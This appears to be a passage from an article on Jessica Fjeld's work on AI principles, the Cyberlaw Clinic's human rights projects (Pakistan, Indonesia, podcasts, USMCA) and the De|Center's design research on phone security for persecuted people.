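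Fjeld thought that people who expect AI to solve social problems make the same mistake as Barlow. She cited Amazon's experimental hiring program, which learned from past employees' records and came to favour men. She said that machine learning systems at the time found patterns but made no value judgments, so they were best suited to work in which a person could supply the judgment. She was also sceptical of a legal scholar's hope that facial recognition could make police stops less biased, since such systems had already misidentified innocent Black men.

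On the podcast, Fjeld was more generous to Microsoft than she had been in Fast Company. She granted that a large company might welcome regulation because it could influence the rules, but she thought Microsoft also sincerely wanted higher minimum standards. Companies owe their shareholders profits, so a company that wants to do the right thing may feel it can't afford to. Regulation helps by imposing the cost on its competitors too.

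She doubted that this would be enough for the largest companies. Facebook and Google rivalled governments in size and influence, and Fjeld found it hard to see how such a company could ever be truly accountable. If accountability were the priority, she said, "we would be starting to talk about breakups". She didn't say how a break-up would work.

Fjeld's profile at the Berkman Klein Center also lists a project called "Responsible Generative AI: Accountable Technical Oversight". Its premise is that generative AI has reached a tipping point much like the one machine learning reached years ago. The profile doesn't describe Fjeld's role in the project.

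## Human rights work, from clinic clients to the De|Center

While Fjeld was comparing general statements about AI, she also supervised students on human rights matters with much narrower aims, such as changing a bill in Pakistan or ending internet shutdowns in Indonesia. The De|Center, where she now works, tries to change the design of phones and apps for people the authorities persecute.

### Speech and privacy work at the clinic

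In 2018 Pakistan's technology ministry was drafting a law on personal data. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group that works on human rights and democracy online, wanted to influence the text before the ministry published it, and asked how other countries had handled the subject. Two students, Audrey Adu-Appiah and Sheeva Nesva, wrote a comparison of the European Union, the United States, Argentina, Morocco and South Korea under Fjeld's supervision.

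The foundation's lawyers drew on the comparison for their recommendations to the ministry. When the draft bill came out that July, Fjeld (2018) reported in *Clinic Supports Pakistani NGO in Shaping New Data Protection Bill* that it included a number of those recommendations. She didn't list them, so it is hard to judge how much the students' research affected the bill. She called the draft "a positive step" after a 2016 cybercrime law that gave the government broad powers to censor.

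The bill then went through one version after another. Privacy International, a British campaign group that followed it for five years, saw progress in each new draft but objected to exceptions for undefined purposes such as "national security" and to a data protection commission that depended on the federal government. When Pakistan's cabinet reportedly approved a version in July 2023, the Global Network Initiative expressed "deep concern" in its *GNI Statement on Recent Digital Regulation Proposals in Pakistan* (2023). Parliament still hadn't passed the bill when Khan and Khan (2025) described the country's privacy law in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

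The clinic's next speech project began after most podcast platforms removed Infowars, the show of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, in 2018, often without explaining which rule he had broken. After discussions with RadioPublic, one of those platforms, students Zach Glasser and Carol Lin wrote a memo with Fjeld on how podcast companies could deal with hateful shows. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *How Podcast Platforms Respond to Hate Speech* (2018) thanks RadioPublic for its help but doesn't call it a client.

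Podcast apps pose an unusual problem because many of them don't store the shows. They read a feed, a file kept elsewhere on the web that lists a show's episodes, so the app often has nothing to delete. It can leave a hateful show alone, or keep it in the search results but stop promoting it. It can also drop the show from its catalogue and search, although anyone who has the feed's address can still play it through the app. The strictest choice is to block the feed. (The clinic's summary promises five options but describes only these four.)

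The memo also examined the wording of the rules. A broad ban, such as Apple's on "hate themes", lets a company act against shows it didn't foresee, but gives podcasters little warning and can lead to arbitrary decisions. Spotify had to revise a vague policy on "hateful conduct" that year after criticism. A narrow rule is clearer, but may not cover an obviously hateful show. Small companies can't listen to thousands of hours of audio in many languages, so a permissive policy may be the only one they can apply consistently.

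The clinic left each company to choose an option according to its mission and its employees' values. Fjeld later spoke to the *New York Times* about moderation for a March 2021 article on hateful shows in Google Podcasts. Brookings' *Policy recommendations for addressing content moderation in podcasts* also treats podcast apps differently from social media because of the feeds.

In spring 2020 the clinic represented Access Now, an international digital rights group, on a complete internet shutdown by the Indonesian government. In August 2019 a video showed Indonesian security agents using racist language while attacking Papuan students, and protests followed. The government slowed mobile internet in the provinces of Papua and West Papua on 19 August and blacked out communications from 21 August to 4 September. Wamena and some other areas stayed offline until 9 September. A journalists' association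 and SAFEnet, a regional free expression network, sued the communications ministry and the president.

Access Now wanted to support them with an amicus brief. Access Now's *Indonesians seek justice after internet shutdown* summarises the brief's arguments that shutdowns violate free expression and access to information, and that shutdowns during protests also violate freedom of association. The brief relied on Indonesia's constitution and two United Nations human rights treaties. Access Now thanked Fjeld, the students Sungjoo Ahn and Sarah Rutherford, and several people from other organisations for help with research, submission, translation and editing.

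The Jakarta State Administrative Court ruled in early June that the shutdowns were unlawful. According to Digital Watch's *Court rules Internet shutdowns in Papua and West Papua unlawful*, the court held that the government could restrict the right to information only in accordance with the law, and ordered the government to apologise to the public. Fjeld (2020) announced the result in *Clinic Supports Access Now to #KeepItOn in Indonesia*. It is unclear how much the brief influenced the judges.

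On 27 October 2021, however, Indonesia's Constitutional Court decided by seven votes to two that the government may block or slow the internet during unrest. Global Voices' *Indonesian court allows internet blocking amid social unrest* (2021) describes this as overturning the Jakarta ruling, although the Constitutional Court was considering the law that authorises blocking rather than the 2019 shutdowns at issue in Jakarta. The difference may not matter much to people in Papua, because SAFEnet had asked the Constitutional Court to set limits on future blocking and didn't get them.

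In July 2020 the clinic and CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, published a report on Article 19.17 of the new trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The article protects platforms from liability for what their users post, much as Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act does. But the agreement lets courts order a platform to remove a post. Someone defamed by a post might therefore get it taken down without being able to collect damages from the platform.

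Fjeld (2020) explained in *230-esque Language in the USMCA* that this balance could serve as a model for amending Section 230. The report found that existing Canadian law, and some proposals to hold social media companies liable, conflicted with the agreement. It advised Canadian legislators to consider changing the law to comply. Fjeld wrote the announcement, which doesn't say who wrote the report, so her part in the report is uncertain.

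Article 19.17 would give American courts more power over platforms than Section 230 does, but it limits what Canada can demand of platforms. In a November 2025 submission on the trade agreement, the Canadian campaign group OpenMedia (2025) complained that the clause "locks Canada into an outdated regulatory model".

The last of these matters concerned privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission was considering rules on commercial surveillance, meaning businesses' collection and use of people's data, and had asked for comments before drafting any. On 21 October 2022 the clinic submitted a comment on transparency on behalf of the Berkman Klein Center and its projects and associates. Fjeld announced it on the clinic's blog three weeks later, but the announcement doesn't establish who drafted the comment.

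### A seat beside the companies

Fjeld also dealt with technology companies through the Global Network Initiative. A government may order a company to hand over a user's messages or block a critic's account, and refusing can put the company's local staff or business at risk. Member companies commit to shared principles for protecting free expression and privacy in such cases. They also accept periodic independent assessments of how they apply them, and the initiative's board reviews the results.

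Fjeld represented the Berkman Klein Center in one of the academic seats on the Global Network Initiative's board. The initiative's *Board of Directors (2017–2020)* lists nine company representatives, including people from Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and ten from outside the industry. Of those ten, five came from civil society groups, three from universities and two from investors.

This mix lets critics of a company question it in private, and companies aren't a majority of the listed members. But companies join voluntarily and can leave, so the initiative has limited power over them.

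### How Design from the Margins works

Afsaneh Rigot, the researcher who wrote *Design from the Margins*, has worked with communities at risk from technology, including her own. Tech Policy Press lists her as a senior researcher at the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center. Her study *Digital Crime Scenes* examines how authorities in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia use digital evidence to persecute LGBTQ people.

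Fjeld's interest in the subject goes back at least to March 2020, when Harvard cancelled an event on queer dating apps and human rights. The Berkman Klein Center lists the event on her profile. On 12 April 2022 she and Rigot discussed the findings of *Digital Crime Scenes* at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs, with Jack Harrison-Quintana of the dating app Grindr and Kathryn Harnett of WhatsApp. Rigot's full report on the method came out a month later.

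Companies usually design for their largest groups of users and call everyone else an "edge case". Rigot calls these people "decentered", a term that puts the responsibility on the designers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don't Call Us Edge Cases* (2022) quotes her view that making these cases central is a matter of justice as well as better design.

The Belfer Center's *Design From the Margins* sets out her method. A company first identifies the people most likely to suffer if others use its product against them, and with the least legal and social protection. It then learns from them how this happens and how they already protect themselves. A dating app's designers might discover, for example, that the police search phones for the app itself, so having it installed is dangerous even if the messages are encrypted.

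Engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff need this research before they decide what to build. They design for the people at greatest risk, judge the product by how well it protects those people, and then adapt it for everyone else. Rigot contrasts this with launching a product worldwide and repairing it for particular communities after it has harmed them. She also warns companies against simply extracting knowledge from people at risk, and thinks ordinary corporate diversity programmes don't go far enough.

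Grindr's disguised icon is an example of such a change, although it predates the report. ARTICLE 19 had studied how police in Egypt, Lebanon and Iran used dating apps against gay men and others, and had worked with the companies on safer designs. In 2018 Grindr began letting users in many countries make its icon look like a calculator or another ordinary tool. This can get someone through a quick search at a checkpoint, though it does little once an officer starts opening apps. Users who don't need the disguise lose nothing by having the option.

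### Why would a company do it?

Many changes cost more than a new icon, because a company may have to pay for research in several countries, delay a launch or stop collecting data it uses for advertising. The users in most danger may also bring in very little revenue. Rigot denies that the purpose of her method is to increase profits, but she argues that a product that protects people under the greatest pressure will be more robust for everybody, so companies also have a business reason to adopt her method.

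That argument is convincing for some features that plenty of people want, such as disappearing messages, but much weaker for features that few customers notice or that reduce advertising income. Rigot doesn't rely on it entirely. In a May 2022 *Wired* article quoted in UMBC's *If Tech Fails to Design for the Most Vulnerable* (2022), she wrote that safety should be a corporate responsibility and cited a Tunisian lawyer's demand, "We are in your application, you must protect us."

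Her report also makes a comparison with architects, whom people expect to design bridges that withstand gales. But architects also have to follow building codes, and they can face lawsuits and prosecution if a bridge falls down. An app company faces far less pressure when police in another country use its product to make an arrest. Fjeld's 2021 argument that regulation makes competitors bear the same costs would fit well with Rigot's method here.

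A company that agrees to a change may reverse it under new management. Rigot, quoted in the forum post *Can We Build Tech That Is Not Oppressive?*, says engineers can make protections "much harder (and more expensive) to undo". A company that uses end-to-end encryption, for example, cannot read its users' messages and would have to redesign the service to hand them over, whereas it could drop a promise not to read them by editing a policy.

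### Fjeld's case against neutrality

Fjeld's essay "Calling All Technologists: The Era of Neutrality Is Over" (8 May 2025) is about technologists and the lawyers who could help them. She wants those who work with social movements to form a coalition and push for structural change as authoritarianism advances. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she urges technologists to "reconnect, as I did, with their core values of social justice" and build tools that authoritarians and oligarchs can't abuse.

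The essay is more openly political than most of her clinic work. The 2018 podcast memo, for instance, treated neutral and consistent moderation as a legitimate goal to be weighed against others. But the clinic chose its clients, and in Indonesia it supported one side of a lawsuit. Fjeld had taken sides for years as a lawyer, and in the essay she asks technologists to take sides too.

Neutrality has a practical defence that has little to do with indifference to injustice. In *Credible Neutrality Matters*, the blogger vrypan (2025) argues that without a trusted referee, people will prefer technology that no government or faction can turn to its own ends. The post is not a reply to Fjeld, but it describes a real drawback of taking sides. People, including some who need a tool's protection, may refuse to rely on it if they suspect its makers favour their opponents.

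The two positions conflict less than the titles suggest. An encrypted messaging app works the same way for a dissident and a police officer, but its developers may have built it because they care about dissidents. Fjeld can therefore ask developers to be partisan without asking for a partisan app. The conflict is harder to avoid when someone must decide which speech to remove or which governments to accept as customers.

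It can also affect the De|Center's own work with companies. In June 2025 the organisation posted that AI weapons were fuelling wars in the Middle East and named Palantir and OpenAI among the companies behind them. Statements like this may help the De|Center gain the trust of people in those wars, but they could make product teams at the companies it criticises less willing to listen.

### The De|Center's research on phones

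Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, added the De|Center in February 2026 and listed it as active. The entry describes it as a centre for community-based research, corporate accountability and changes to the design of technology. Fjeld manages the organisation, but Rigot is the credited author of its main pieces on phones and apps from late 2025.

In September 2025 the De|Center published Rigot's "Secure Tech Cannot Be a Luxury Item". She observes that people in wars and other crises often depend on tools that exploit them, because more secure tools have everyday requirements they can't meet, such as verifying a phone number. Someone who has lost their SIM card, or can't safely register one, may be unable to open an account. Rigot wants developers to give access the same priority as security.

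Her next article, "The Body as a Password" (November 2025), deals with unlocking phones by face or fingerprint. Every research participant who was detained by the authorities and had these features switched on reported being violently forced to unlock their phone. Those who used only a passcode had some ability to refuse, to delay, or to hide what was on the phone. The De|Center held a session on the subject at the Mozilla Festival that month, titled "FaceID(ictator): Authoritarians Love Biometrics. We Don't."

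The finding is about people in detention, so it doesn't show how often this happens to phone users in general. The weakness it identifies is plausible, because an officer can hold a phone up to someone's face but needs the person to reveal a passcode. Passcodes don't remove the danger, since police can also use violence to get them.

The issue also arises under US law, well beyond the countries in Rigot's earlier research. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) reported that an FBI warrant let agents use the face or fingers of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, to unlock her devices, but barred them from asking her for specifics about her biometric settings. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought this limit probably came from a 2025 appeals court decision that unlocking a phone with one's body can count as testimony, which the Fifth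 Amendment protects.

But face and fingerprint unlocking also protects people. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Is it safe to unlock my phone with my face* points out that it prevents security cameras from recording a passcode as someone types it. A commuter who worries about thieves watching the screen may be safer with it on, while a protester who expects arrest is probably safer with it off.

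This is a problem for Rigot's claim that what designers create for decentered people will "always be generalizable" to everyone else. A phone without biometric unlocking would suit the protester but could leave the commuter worse off. A quick way to turn off biometric unlocking before a protest or a border crossing would serve both, if the person at risk knows about it and has time to use it.
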